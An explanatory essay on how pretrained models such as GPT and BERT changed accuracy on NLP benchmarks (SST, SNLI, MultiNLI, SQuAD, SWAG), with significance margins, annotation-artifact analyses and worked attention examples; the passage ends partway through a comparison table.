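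The model was much less useful outside reviews. In rating how similar two image captions are in meaning, it reached a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.86 for skip-thought vectors. Even on business reviews from Yelp, its accuracy rose by little more than a percentage point, to 95.22%, as the number of labels grew 10,000-fold. A linear classifier based on counts of word sequences reached 95.64%.

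Radford and colleagues concluded that pretraining text has to resemble the task. They thought it unrealistic to expect a model trained on romance and fantasy novels to capture the exact sentiment of a review. A year later, GPT, which was pretrained on a book collection that included those genres, came within half a point of the sentiment neuron on SST-2. Although GPT also benefited from fine-tuning and had about ten times as many labelled examples, a general corpus could now nearly match one chosen for the task.

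The successor to the sentiment neuron came out of work on faster software. OpenAI's *Block Sparse GPU Kernels*, by Gray, Radford and Kingma, describes code that skips blocks of weights fixed at zero. The code was released in December 2017 and covered in The Register's *OpenAI uses cunning code to speed up GPU machine learning*. With most connections removed, an LSTM could have almost 20,000 units, five times as many as a dense network with a similar number of weights. The sparse network beat the dense one on every sentiment dataset they tried. The GPT paper lists the sparse network's SST-2 score of 93.2% as the previous record.

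### Which steps are larger than chance?

A different sample of test sentences would give a slightly different score. For a system with true accuracy $p$ and $n$ test sentences, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{1821}}\approx0.0070$$

at 90% accuracy, or 0.7 points. A single score therefore has a 95% margin of about 1.4 points either way.

The margin for the difference between two systems depends on how often they fail on the same sentences, because only sentences that exactly one system labels correctly affect the difference. If these make up a share $d$ of the $n$ test sentences and the gain is $\delta$, the standard error of the gain is $\sqrt{(d-\delta^2)/n}$. Since $d$ can't be calculated from the published scores, the table uses two assumptions. The first is that the two systems' errors are unrelated, and the second is that the worse system also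 mislabels half of the sentences that the better one mislabels. The last two columns show the smallest gain that would exceed the 95% margin.

| Step on SST-2 | Gain | Margin if errors are unrelated | Margin if half are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor network to Kim | 1.8 | 2.23 | 1.75 |
| Kim to Tree-LSTM | 0.8 | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| Tree-LSTM to neural semantic encoder | 1.7 | 2.04 | 1.59 |
| Encoder to 30-model ensemble | 0.5 | 1.95 | 1.47 |
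| Ensemble to sentiment neuron | 1.6 | 1.86 | 1.44 |
| Sentiment neuron to sparse successor | 1.4 | 1.71 | 1.31 |
| Sparse successor to larger BERT | 1.7 | 1.54 | 1.20 |

If the errors are unrelated, only BERT's step exceeds the margin. If half are shared, five of the seven steps exceed it, several of them narrowly. The second assumption is more realistic because some sentences are hard for every system. BERT's step is the clearest because the margin shrinks as accuracy rises, not because its gain is the largest. The smaller BERT was only 0.3 points, or about five sentences, ahead of the sparse LSTM. Gains over two steps are easier to establish. For example, the 3.0-point gain from the ensemble to the sparse LSTM is well outside either margin.

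SST-2 shares this limitation with other GLUE tasks. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found that several GLUE test sets are too small for most attempted comparisons with the best models. Sampling error also doesn't include variation between training runs. Peters and colleagues' ELMo runs on SST-5, for example, had a standard deviation of half a point.

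RoBERTa's gain over BERT was at least as clear as BERT's own gain over earlier models. On the 872 development sentences, RoBERTa scored 2.7 points higher than BERT-large, and the margin of error is 2.0 points if the two models' errors are unrelated.

The systems also differ in their labelled data. The sentiment neuron and its successor used only whole sentences. CoVe and ELMo also trained on phrases of at least four words, which gave CoVe about 56,400 examples for SST-2. Devlin and colleagues list 67,000 training examples for BERT, which must include phrases because the treebank has far fewer sentences. Some of BERT's lead over the sparse LSTM may come from this extra data, but Devlin and colleagues didn't test this by training BERT on whole sentences alone.

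### Why SST-5 stayed near 55%

From the tensor network to BERT, accuracy rose by similar amounts on both versions, 9.8 points on SST-5 and 9.5 on SST-2. But these gains removed 65% of the errors on SST-2 and only 18% on SST-5, where BERT still mislabelled more than four sentences in ten.

Most of those errors are probably about how strong the sentiment is, or whether the sentence expresses any. On SST-2, BERT confuses positive and negative in 5.1% of sentences, which would be about 4% of the SST-5 test set because that set also includes neutral sentences. If the five-label model is about as good at telling positive from negative, roughly nine in ten of its errors are of other kinds.

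Label noise matters much more for these finer distinctions. Suppose the slider runs from 0 to 1, each label covers a fifth of it and the judges' average decides the label. A sentence with an average of 0.79 would be labeled positive, but if one of the three judges had moved the slider one position further, the average would be 0.804 and the label would be very positive. A system that learned exactly how people rate sentences on average would still lose points on such cases. SST-2 largely avoids this problem because it counts both labels as positive and leaves out many of the sentences near the middle. Socher and colleagues report no human score for five labels, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error is due to noise.

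*Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* (2019) collected difficult sentences from existing datasets and traced classifiers' errors on them to 18 linguistic and other phenomena.

Differences in training data may also explain why the sentiment neuron set a record on SST-2 but not on SST-5. For SST-5, it was trained on 8,544 labelled sentences, while CoVe was trained on about 94,200 sentences and phrases. Separating positive from negative with the neuron required only a few labels, but learning where people draw the line between "positive" and "very positive" may require many more.

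BERT's result on SST-5 came a year after its release, in *Fine-grained Sentiment Classification using BERT* (2019). *Language Representation Models for Fine-Grained Sentiment Classification* (2020) calls BERT's 55.5% the best published accuracy, but Brahma's BiLSTM with CoVe had scored 56.2% in 2018. The difference is too small to rank the two systems. With 2,210 test sentences and accuracies near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two systems is about 2.9 points if their errors are unrelated, and no single improvement after the 2015 Tree-LSTM exceeds it. *The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration* (2026), which uses the 2019 BERT model to analyse psychotherapy sessions, describes the gains since 2019 as very moderate.

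## Entailment: SNLI from 2015 and MultiNLI from 2017

The record on SNLI rose from 78.2% in 2015 to 88.6% before any record-setting system used contextual vectors. BERT-based systems had added another 3.3 points by 2019. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, BERT scored 7.4 points higher than the best single system that used only pretrained word vectors. The gain was larger on MultiNLI mostly because earlier systems made more errors there.

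### How crowdworkers wrote the pairs

Bowman and colleagues took SNLI's premises from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 photo captions. About 2,500 crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the workers' instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

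Entailment is hard to label when it is unclear whether two sentences are about the same things, as is often the case. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Captions avoid this problem because annotators can usually assume that two sentences describing one photo are about the same things. But captions rarely mention beliefs, possibilities or the past.

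*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) repeated the procedure with ten genres of text to create MultiNLI. The training data cover fiction, government documents, the magazine Slate, telephone conversations and travel guides. Half of the test data, the "matched" set, comes from the same five genres. The "mismatched" half comes from five others, including face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters and the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001.

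| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 550,152 | 392,702 |
| Test pairs | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Average premise length (words) | 14.1 | 22.3 |
| Pairs with a modal verb such as "should" | under 1% | 28% |
| Pairs with a negation | 5% | 31% |
| Pairs with a verb of belief such as "think" | under 1% | 19% |
| All five annotators agree | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Individual label matches the majority label | 89.0% | 88.7% |

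Williams and colleagues had expected more disagreement about abstract text, but agreement was almost the same on both datasets. On SNLI, annotators disagreed most about the neutral label. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral.

The figures of 89.0% and 88.7% are slightly too high as human scores, because each annotator's own vote helps to decide the majority label.

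### From separate sentences to word-by-word attention

Bowman and colleagues' LSTM turned each sentence separately into a list of 100 numbers, and a small network then compared the two lists. This system scored 77.6%, while a classifier based on hand-designed features, such as word overlap and pairs of words from the two sentences, scored 78.2%.

Encoding the sentences separately is difficult because the network has to summarise the premise without any information about which details the hypothesis will mention. In *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015) removed this restriction in steps. Starting the hypothesis LSTM from the final memory of the premise LSTM gave 80.9%. Attention over the premise after the last word of the hypothesis raised this to 82.3%, and attention at every word raised it to 83.5%. The initial rise from 77.6%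 may also be partly due to different word vectors, since Rocktäschel and colleagues used fixed word2vec vectors and Bowman and colleagues had updated GloVe vectors during training.

*A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) dropped the LSTMs. Its network aligns each word with related words in the other sentence, compares the aligned words and adds up the results. If the premise is that Bob cannot sleep because of thunder and lightning, aligning "cannot sleep" with "awake" is enough to accept "Bob is awake". Aligning "thunder and lightning" with "sunny" is enough to reject "It is sunny outside".

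This network scored 86.3% without using word order. It had only 382,000 weights, not counting its fixed GloVe vectors, about a ninth as many as an LSTM system with the same score. Adding attention within each sentence, with some information about the distance between words, raised accuracy to 86.8%. Both versions wrongly predicted that "A band playing with fans watching" entails "A band watches the fans play", but such pairs are evidently too rare in SNLI to lower accuracy much.

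### How ESIM aligns two sentences

ESIM, the network to which Peters and colleagues later added ELMo, combines this kind of alignment with LSTMs. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2016), in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*, first run a BiLSTM over each sentence, so that each word's vector reflects its context. If $a_i$ is the vector of word $i$ in the premise and $b_j$ that of word $j$ in the hypothesis, their dot product $e_{ij}=a_i^{\top}b_j$ measures how closely the words are related. Each hypothesis word then receives a weighted average of the premise's vectors:

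$$\tilde b_j=\sum_i\frac{e^{e_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{e_{kj}}}\,a_i$$

The network joins four vectors for each word: the original, the average, their difference and their entry-by-entry product.

$$m_j=[\,b_j;\;\tilde b_j;\;b_j-\tilde b_j;\;b_j\odot\tilde b_j\,]$$

It does the same for each premise word. A second BiLSTM processes the results, and a classifier predicts the label from the average and maximum of its outputs.

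In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis describes a man driving down a lonely road. In a simplified version with made-up vectors, "lonely" is (2, −1) and the premise has only two words, "car" (0, 1) and "crowd" (2, 1). Their dot products with "lonely" are −1 and 3, which give weights of 0.018 and 0.982. The weighted average is (1.96, 1), almost the vector of "crowd". Subtracting it from "lonely" leaves (0.04, −2). The near-zero first entry indicates that the words concern the same topic, and the large second entry indicates that their meanings conflict, which suggests a contradiction.

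ESIM scored 88.0%. Without attention from the hypothesis to the premise, accuracy fell to 86.5%, and without the differences and products it fell to 87.0%. Chen and colleagues reached 88.6% by averaging ESIM's predictions with those of a second network that follows each sentence's grammatical structure.

### The SNLI scores by date

Most of the scores below come from *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, a Stanford NLP Group web page that lists published results. The fourth column is for ensembles.

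| Date | System | One network | Several networks | Pretraining beyond word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | LSTM, sentences encoded separately | 77.6 | – | No |
| 2015 | Hand-designed features | 78.2 | – | No |
| 2015 | Word-by-word attention | 83.5 | – | No |
| 2015 | Word-by-word matching LSTM | 86.1 | – | No |
| 2016 | Decomposable attention | 86.8 | – | No |
| 2016 | Neural tree indexer | 87.3 | – | No |
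| 2016 | ESIM | 88.0 | 88.6 | No |
| August 2017 | CoVe | 88.1 | – | Yes, translation |
| February 2018 | ELMo added to ESIM | 88.7 | 89.3 | Yes, news |
| June 2018 | GPT | 89.9 | – | Yes, books |
| 2019 | SJRC (BERT with semantic roles) | 91.3 | – | Yes, books and Wikipedia |
| 2019 | MT-DNN (BERT trained on several tasks) | 91.6 | – | Yes, books and Wikipedia |
| 2019 | SemBERT (BERT with semantic roles) | 91.9 | – | Yes, books and Wikipedia |

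From the hand-designed features to SemBERT, accuracy rose by 13.7 points, 10.4 of them before CoVe. The early rise removed 48% of the errors, and the later systems removed 29% of those that remained. Bowman and colleagues' LSTM already used GloVe word vectors, so the 11 points between it and Chen and colleagues' 88.6% came mainly from better networks, above all from comparing the two sentences word by word.

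McCann and colleagues present CoVe's score as a record for single networks, but it was half a point below Chen and colleagues' combined system. ELMo's gain of 0.7 points over the same network without it was also small. Differences between implementations could be larger. When Williams and colleagues trained their own version of ESIM on SNLI, it scored 86.7%, 1.3 points below the published result.

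GPT's small lead over the ELMo ensemble could be due to chance. With about 9,800 scored test pairs, if the two systems share half of their errors, the 95% margin for the difference between them is about 0.6 points, which is as large as the lead. An ensemble of task-specific recurrent networks from 2018 scored 90.1%, slightly higher than GPT. The BERT-based systems were the first to clearly exceed these scores, but each added something to BERT, so their scores don't measure BERT alone.

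### The MultiNLI scores by date

Williams and colleagues trained three baselines with GloVe vectors. In the 2017 competition on MultiNLI, entrants had to encode each sentence separately. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, by Nangia, Williams and colleagues, reports 74.5% for the best single model. The scores for BERT and the ELMo system come from Devlin and colleagues.

| Date | System | Matched | Mismatched | Pretraining beyond word vectors |
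|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sum of word vectors | 64.8 | 64.5 | No |
| 2017 | BiLSTM, sentences encoded separately | 66.9 | 66.9 | No |
| 2017 | ESIM | 72.3 | 72.1 | No |
| 2017 | Best single model in the competition | 74.5 | – | No |
| 2018 | BiLSTM with ELMo and attention | 76.4 | 76.1 | Yes, news |
| 2018 | Stochastic answer network | 79.3 | 78.7 | No |
| 2018 | Stochastic answer network, 3 models | 80.6 | 80.1 | No |
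| June 2018 | GPT | 82.1 | 81.4 | Yes, books |
| October 2018 | BERT, smaller version | 84.6 | 83.4 | Yes, books and Wikipedia |
| October 2018 | BERT, larger version | 86.7 | 85.9 | Yes, books and Wikipedia |
| 2019 | RoBERTa (development data) | 90.2 | – | Yes, books, Wikipedia and web text |
| – | Individual annotators | 88.7 (both sets) | 88.7 (both sets) | – |

The matched score rose by 14.4 points between ESIM and the larger BERT. The stochastic answer network, which used GloVe, accounts for 7.0 of those points with a single model and 8.3 with three. MultiNLI came out after researchers had developed attention for SNLI, so the early progress looks smaller on MultiNLI. If we count instead from the BiLSTM that encodes the sentences separately, which is the closest equivalent of SNLI's first LSTM, 63% of the rise came before GPT.

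The BiLSTM with ELMo scored 2.9 points below a single stochastic answer network, so contextual vectors alone were not enough for a record, and a better task-specific network could still improve the score more than ELMo did. BERT's larger version scored 2.0 points below the agreement rate of individual annotators, and RoBERTa exceeded that rate by 1.5 points.

### Why the gain was larger on MultiNLI

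SNLI's captions describe a narrow range of scenes, mostly in short, concrete sentences, so a network can learn much of what it needs from the 550,000 labelled pairs. MultiNLI averages fewer than 80,000 training pairs per genre, and its sentences are longer, with many more modal verbs, negations and verbs of belief. A network therefore has more to gain on MultiNLI from pretraining on general text.

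SNLI's training data also helped little on other genres. Adding them to MultiNLI's training data raised ESIM's matched accuracy only from 72.3% to 72.4%. When Williams and colleagues trained ESIM only on MultiNLI, it scored 60.7% on SNLI, 26 points less than when they trained it on SNLI.

GPT led the single stochastic answer network by almost the same margin on the matched and mismatched sets, and BERT's larger version led it by 7.4 and 7.2 points. Pretraining was thus about equally useful for familiar and unfamiliar genres, so the new genres in the test data don't explain the larger gain.

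A simpler reason is that MultiNLI had more errors left to remove. The table below starts from 88.6% on SNLI and 79.3% on MultiNLI, both without contextual vectors. The BERT result for SNLI comes from SemBERT. The last column assumes that 6% of the labels in each dataset are too arbitrary for any system to predict. The true share is unknown, but it can't be much higher on SNLI, where a RoBERTa-based system reached 93.1% in 2021.

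| Dataset and system | Gain in points | Errors removed | Predictable errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, GPT | 1.3 | 11% | 24% |
| MultiNLI, GPT | 2.8 | 14% | 19% |
| SNLI, BERT-based | 3.3 | 29% | 61% |
| MultiNLI, BERT | 7.4 | 36% | 50% |

Pretraining gained more than twice as many points on MultiNLI as on SNLI, but there is little sign that it removed a larger part of the errors. It removed only a slightly larger share of all errors on MultiNLI, and a smaller share of the predictable errors. The variety of MultiNLI's text may explain why earlier systems made so many errors on it.

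### Labels that need no premise

Crowdworkers who write hundreds of hypotheses tend to fall into habits that can reveal the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on counts of words and word pairs in the hypothesis, without the premise.

| System | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | MultiNLI, mismatched |
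|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| Hypothesis only | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

On SNLI, this classifier did much better than the 50.4% scored by one of Bowman and colleagues' baselines, which used both sentences but only their word overlap and lengths.

Negations such as "nobody" and "never" often signal a contradiction. So does "sleeping", because it contradicts almost any activity in a photo. Workers often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a reason, a purpose or an adjective, which made the hypotheses longer. For entailment, they chose general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". Some of these habits may come from the instructions, whose example of entailment contains both "animals" and "outdoors".

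These cues could account for much of the early scores. Bowman and colleagues' LSTM scored 43.3 points above always choosing the most common label, and a model given only the hypothesis gets 32.7 of those points, or 76%. For the BiLSTM baseline on MultiNLI, the share is 59%. The networks may have relied on the cues less than these shares suggest, since they could have got some of the same pairs right by comparing the sentences.

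To test how heavily stronger systems relied on the cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which their classifier labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. They then retrained three networks. DIIN, the most accurate of the three, compares every word of one sentence with every word of the other.

| Network | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, easy | MultiNLI matched, hard |
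|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

All three did far worse on the hard pairs. The drop somewhat exaggerates their dependence on cues, because the hard set consists of pairs on which the usual cues mislead the models. For example, if most contradictions containing "no" are in the easy set, "no" will mostly appear with other labels in the hard set.

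The improvements from one network to the next look more genuine than the overall scores. From decomposable attention to DIIN, accuracy rose by 3.3 points on SNLI's hard pairs and 1.0 on its easy ones. Only a third of SNLI's pairs are hard, but they account for about 60% of the gain, and MultiNLI's hard pairs account for about three quarters of the gain there. Gururangan and colleagues did not test GPT or BERT, so their experiment can't show whether the gains from pretraining follow the same pattern.

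The hypothesis-only score is a better starting point than chance for measuring progress in comparing sentences. On MultiNLI's matched set, BERT's 7.4-point lead over the single stochastic answer network is 14% of the total gain measured from the score for always guessing the most common label, but 23% measured from the hypothesis-only score of 53.9%. On SNLI, the same change of starting point raises the share of the gain that came after Chen and colleagues' 88.6% from 6% to 13%.

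Removing the cues has proved difficult. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar cues in pairs written by language models, so hurried crowdworkers are not the only source. Training can also give less weight to pairs that a hypothesis-only model already gets right. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), this changed accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points. Ordinary test accuracy is a poor measure of such methods, because the test pairs contain the same cues as the training pairs.

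## Reading comprehension and the value of task-specific networks

BERT's best SQuAD score was 1.5 points above the previous record. On SWAG, a multiple-choice test about what happens next in a video, BERT scored 27.1 points more than the best recurrent network. One reason for the larger gain on SWAG is that researchers had spent two years designing networks for SQuAD, while SWAG was two months old when BERT appeared. Another is that a language model wrote SWAG's wrong answers, and BERT could often identify them by their style.

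### What SQuAD questions require

Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 SQuAD questions by hand. In 64% of them, the sentence with the answer has a different syntactic structure from the question, and in 33% it uses a synonym for a key word. Only 14% require information from several sentences. A system can therefore answer many questions by finding the part of the passage that matches the question and choosing a nearby phrase of the right type.

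The logistic regression baseline for SQuAD scored 51.0 F1 using 180 million hand-designed features, such as the number of words a sentence shares with the question. It picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time, so more than half of its lost points came from choosing the wrong words within that sentence. It did best on dates, with 72.1 F1, and worst on verb phrases such as "returned to Earth", with 31.2. People scored 93.9 on dates and 82.4 on verb phrases.

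### BiDAF's attention in two directions

Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016), in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, raised the validation score to 77.3 F1 with a network called BiDAF. Its input for each word is a fixed GloVe vector joined to a character vector. A BiLSTM then computes a vector $h_t$ for each passage word and $u_j$ for each question word, and the network scores the similarity of every such pair:

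$$S_{tj}=w^{\top}[\,h_t;\;u_j;\;h_t\odot u_j\,]$$

The weights $w$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. BiDAF uses these scores twice. Passage-to-question attention gives each passage word a weighted average of the question's vectors:

$$\tilde u_t=\sum_j\frac{e^{S_{tj}}}{\sum_k e^{S_{tk}}}\,u_j$$

Question-to-passage attention produces a single vector for the whole passage, with most of the weight on words that closely match some word of the question:

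$$\tilde h=\sum_t\frac{e^{m_t}}{\sum_k e^{m_k}}\,h_t,\qquad m_t=\max_j S_{tj}$$

The example pairs the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" with a passage in which precipitation "falls under gravity". The table uses made-up similarities between two question words and three passage words.

| Passage word | Similarity to "causes" | Similarity to "fall" | Weight on "causes" | Weight on "fall" | Weight in $\tilde h$ |
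|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls | 0 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| under | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| gravity | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The vector for "falls" now contains mostly "fall" from the question, and the vector for "under" contains mostly "causes". The answer, "gravity", gets little weight in $\tilde h$ because it resembles nothing in the question. BiDAF connects it with its neighbours by joining four vectors for each passage word, $[h_t;\tilde u_t;h_t\odot\tilde u_t;h_t\odot\tilde h]$, and running another two-layer BiLSTM over the passage. This BiLSTM can use the matches at "falls" and "under" when it processes "gravity". The output layers then predict where the answer starts and ends.

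Removing passage-to-question attention from BiDAF lowered F1 from 77.3 to 67.7, and removing question-to-passage attention lowered it to 73.7. Removing the GloVe vectors, which left only character vectors, lowered it the most, to 66.8. This 10.5-point loss is almost the same as the 10.6-point difference McCann and colleagues found between random and GloVe vectors in a different SQuAD network. About 40% of BiDAF's lead over logistic regression therefore depended on pretrained word vectors.

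### How much design did SQuAD need?

BiDAF's ablation probably exaggerates the importance of attention, because it removes attention from a network built around it. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, instead built FastQA, a network with no word-by-word attention between question and passage. FastQA appends two numbers to each passage word's vector. The first is 1 if the word also occurs in the question and 0 otherwise. The second measures the word's similarity to the question's words, giving more weight to question words that match few places in the passage. A single BiLSTM processes the extended vectors.

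FastQA scored 77.1 F1 on the test set, against 77.3 for BiDAF. An extended version with attention reached 78.9. Attention therefore added about 2 points to a good simple network, far less than the 9.6 points BiDAF lost without passage-to-question attention. Weissenborn and colleagues explain FastQA's success with a question that asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage spreads the relevant information over two sentences, but a reader who knows nothing about the topic could still answer by looking for a date next to the church's name.

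Microsoft Research Asia's *R-NET* (2017) added another kind of attention, from each passage word to the rest of the passage, so that evidence far from a possible answer could affect its score. It reached 79.5 F1 on the validation data, and a revised version reached 80.6. The same report lists several additions that brought no improvement: a separate model to rank sentences, information about grammar, extra reasoning steps in the output layer, and training on machine-generated questions. The sentence-ranking model picked the right sentence 86% of the time, compared with more than 92% for the ordinary network.

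### BERT's two learned vectors

BiDAF has about 2.6 million weights, while the larger BERT model adds only 2,048 for SQuAD, in a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$. BiDAF uses separate components to encode the question and passage, compare them, and process the passage again. BERT receives the question and passage as one sequence, so any of its layers can perform any of these steps.

The same output layer also works for SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 version with more than 50,000 unanswerable questions. Devlin and colleagues treat "no answer" as an answer that starts and ends at the classification symbol at the front of the input. The score for "no answer" is $S\cdot C+E\cdot C$, where $C$ is that symbol's top-layer vector. BERT gives an answer only when the score of the best span in the passage exceeds this score by a set margin.

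Some of BERT's advantage comes from processing the question and passage together in one transformer, which helps even without pretraining. Bao, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Inspecting Unification of Encoding and Matching with Transformer*, trained two 12-layer transformers on SQuAD with fixed GloVe vectors and no pretrained language model. One encoded the question and passage separately in its first three layers, then compared them in a special matching layer, and scored 83.1 F1. The other received both texts as one sequence and scored 84.2. Its attention weights suggest that the first three layers mostly compared the passage with the question and the fourth mostly related passage words to each other, whereas researchers had been building networks that encoded each text before comparing the two.

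The smaller BERT scored 88.5 on the same data, 4.3 points more than Bao and colleagues' joint network. Its vectors are also six times as long, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference.

### The SQuAD scores by date

The table shows F1 on the test set.

| Date | System | One network | Several networks | Pretraining beyond word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Logistic regression | 51.0 | – | No |
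| 2016 | Match-LSTM | 73.7 | 77.0 | No |
| Late 2016 | BiDAF | 77.3 | 81.1 | No |
| March 2017 | R-NET | 80.7 | 84.0 | No |
| November 2017 | ELMo added to a BiDAF variant | 85.8 | – | Yes, news |
| 2018 | nlnet | – | 91.7 | Not published |
| October 2018 | BERT, larger version | 91.8 | 93.2 | Yes, books and Wikipedia |

The best score rose by 42.2 points from logistic regression to BERT, and 40.7 of those points (96%) came before BERT. BERT made 18% fewer errors than nlnet. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates the first score above the human score of 91.2 to September 2018, a month before BERT.

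Not all of those 40.7 points can be credited to task-specific networks. Devlin and colleagues could find no up-to-date public descriptions of the top systems, and the leaderboard allowed any public training data, so some may have used ELMo or something like it. The best system in the table that clearly used only word vectors is R-NET, which scored 80.7 as a single network and 84.0 as an ensemble of 18. Among published single systems, BERT led by 6.0 points instead of 1.5. Devlin and colleagues also trained BERT on questions from another dataset, TriviaQA, before SQuAD, which added at most 0.4 points.

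The human score is also easier to beat than it looks. A system can match any of the crowdworkers' answers, including the one held out to measure human performance, so it has more chances to be right than the human does. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), the workers' instructions suggested spending only 24 seconds on each question.

BERT's lead was larger on SQuAD 2.0, where the human score is a majority vote and researchers had had only a few months to design networks. It scored 83.1 F1, compared with 78.0 for the best earlier single system and 89.5 for people. This removed 23% of the errors, only a little more than on the original test. Systems reached the human score in March 2019, and by June 2021 Stanford's leaderboard had an entry with 93.2.

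### SWAG's machine-written answers

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 questions built from pairs of consecutive video captions. The system gets the first caption and the subject of the second, and has to choose among four endings. In one question, a woman on stage sits down at a piano. In the correct ending she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and in a wrong one she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

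People had written the wrong answers in earlier datasets and left cues in them, as in SNLI. To avoid this, Zellers and colleagues generated the wrong endings and filtered them:

1. An LSTM language model, pretrained on books and fine-tuned on video captions, wrote 1,023 endings for each question.
2. A group of simple classifiers learned to tell real endings from generated ones on 80% of the questions, using features such as length, word choice and predictability.
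3. On the remaining questions, the algorithm replaced wrong endings that the classifiers found easy with harder ones from the pool.
4. The algorithm repeated steps 2 and 3 with new random splits until the classifiers did little better than chance.
5. Crowdworkers checked the results and removed gibberish and endings that were as good as the real one.

The filtering worked against simple models. A classifier based on short word sequences scored 67.0% on SNLI without the premise, but only about 29% on SWAG, where guessing gives 25%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that the filtering worked much less well against pretrained transformers. When they gave BERT only the four endings, without the first caption or the subject, its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words in each ending, BERT still scored 60.4%, higher than the best ELMo system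 had scored with the full, unshuffled text.

The cause was the LSTM that wrote the endings. When Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy never fell below about 75%, so nearly all of the LSTM's endings must have had some recognisable quality. With endings written by GPT, BERT's accuracy dropped below 30%. Zellers and colleagues used GPT and BERT in this way to build HellaSwag, which also includes passages from how-to articles.

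| System | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM with GloVe | 52.7 | – |
| ESIM with ELMo | 59.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT | 78.0 | 41.7 |
| BERT, smaller version | 81.6 (development data) | 40.5 |
| BERT, larger version | 86.3 | 47.3 |
| Majority vote of five people | 88.0 | 95.6 |

On SWAG, ELMo made 14% fewer errors than the GloVe system, GPT made 46% fewer than ELMo, and BERT made 38% fewer than GPT. GPT made the largest improvement, and BERT contributed only a quarter of the 33.6-point gain from GloVe to BERT. BERT's score is within the margin of error of the human score, which comes from only 100 questions.

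Better recognition of the style of generated endings could explain all of this progress. Without context, the best ELMo network scored about 43% and BERT 74.8%, a gain of some 32 points, compared with 27 points when context was included. This explanation probably underrates BERT, because some endings are implausible in any context, and rejecting those takes real knowledge. Context also removed about 47% of the errors BERT made without it, compared with 29% for the ELMo systems.

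HellaSwag has the opposite bias. Its wrong endings were selected because BERT had failed to recognize them as wrong, so BERT's score is low by design, and the filtering may also explain why GPT scored just above the smaller BERT. Still, BERT scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag after training on SWAG, so it had clearly not learned a general skill from SWAG.

SWAG's newness matters as much as its flaws. ESIM was designed for entailment, and Zellers and colleagues changed little more than its output layer. Nobody had yet built a network for SWAG the way R-NET was built for SQuAD, so the first scores were low and left GPT and BERT more room to improve.

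RACE falls between the two. Its questions come from school exams, so the wrong answers don't have SWAG's problem. GPT raised the record from 53.3% to 59.0%. Liu and colleagues' masked networks, which were about the same size as GPT, scored 63.0% to 65.6% on the development data. Masked pretraining thus improved on GPT by about as much as GPT had improved on the previous record.

### Did better pretraining make network design less valuable?

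If pretrained vectors already supply some of what a task-specific network would compute, replacing a simple network with a better one should improve results less when the input vectors are better. Three experiments ran a simpler and a more elaborate network with both GloVe and ELMo. For MultiNLI, Wang and colleagues added attention modelled on BiDAF's to the BiLSTM baseline in GLUE. For SWAG, the two networks are a plain LSTM and ESIM, compared on the validation data. The SQuAD figures come from a toolkit by Naver, a South Korean internet company, and compare BiDAF with DocQA, the variant of BiDAF that Peters and colleagues used for ELMo.

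| Task | Change of network | Gain with GloVe | Gain with ELMo | Errors removed with GloVe | Errors removed with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched | Attention added (70.3 to 74.2; 72.9 to 76.9) | 3.9 | 4.0 | 13% | 15% |
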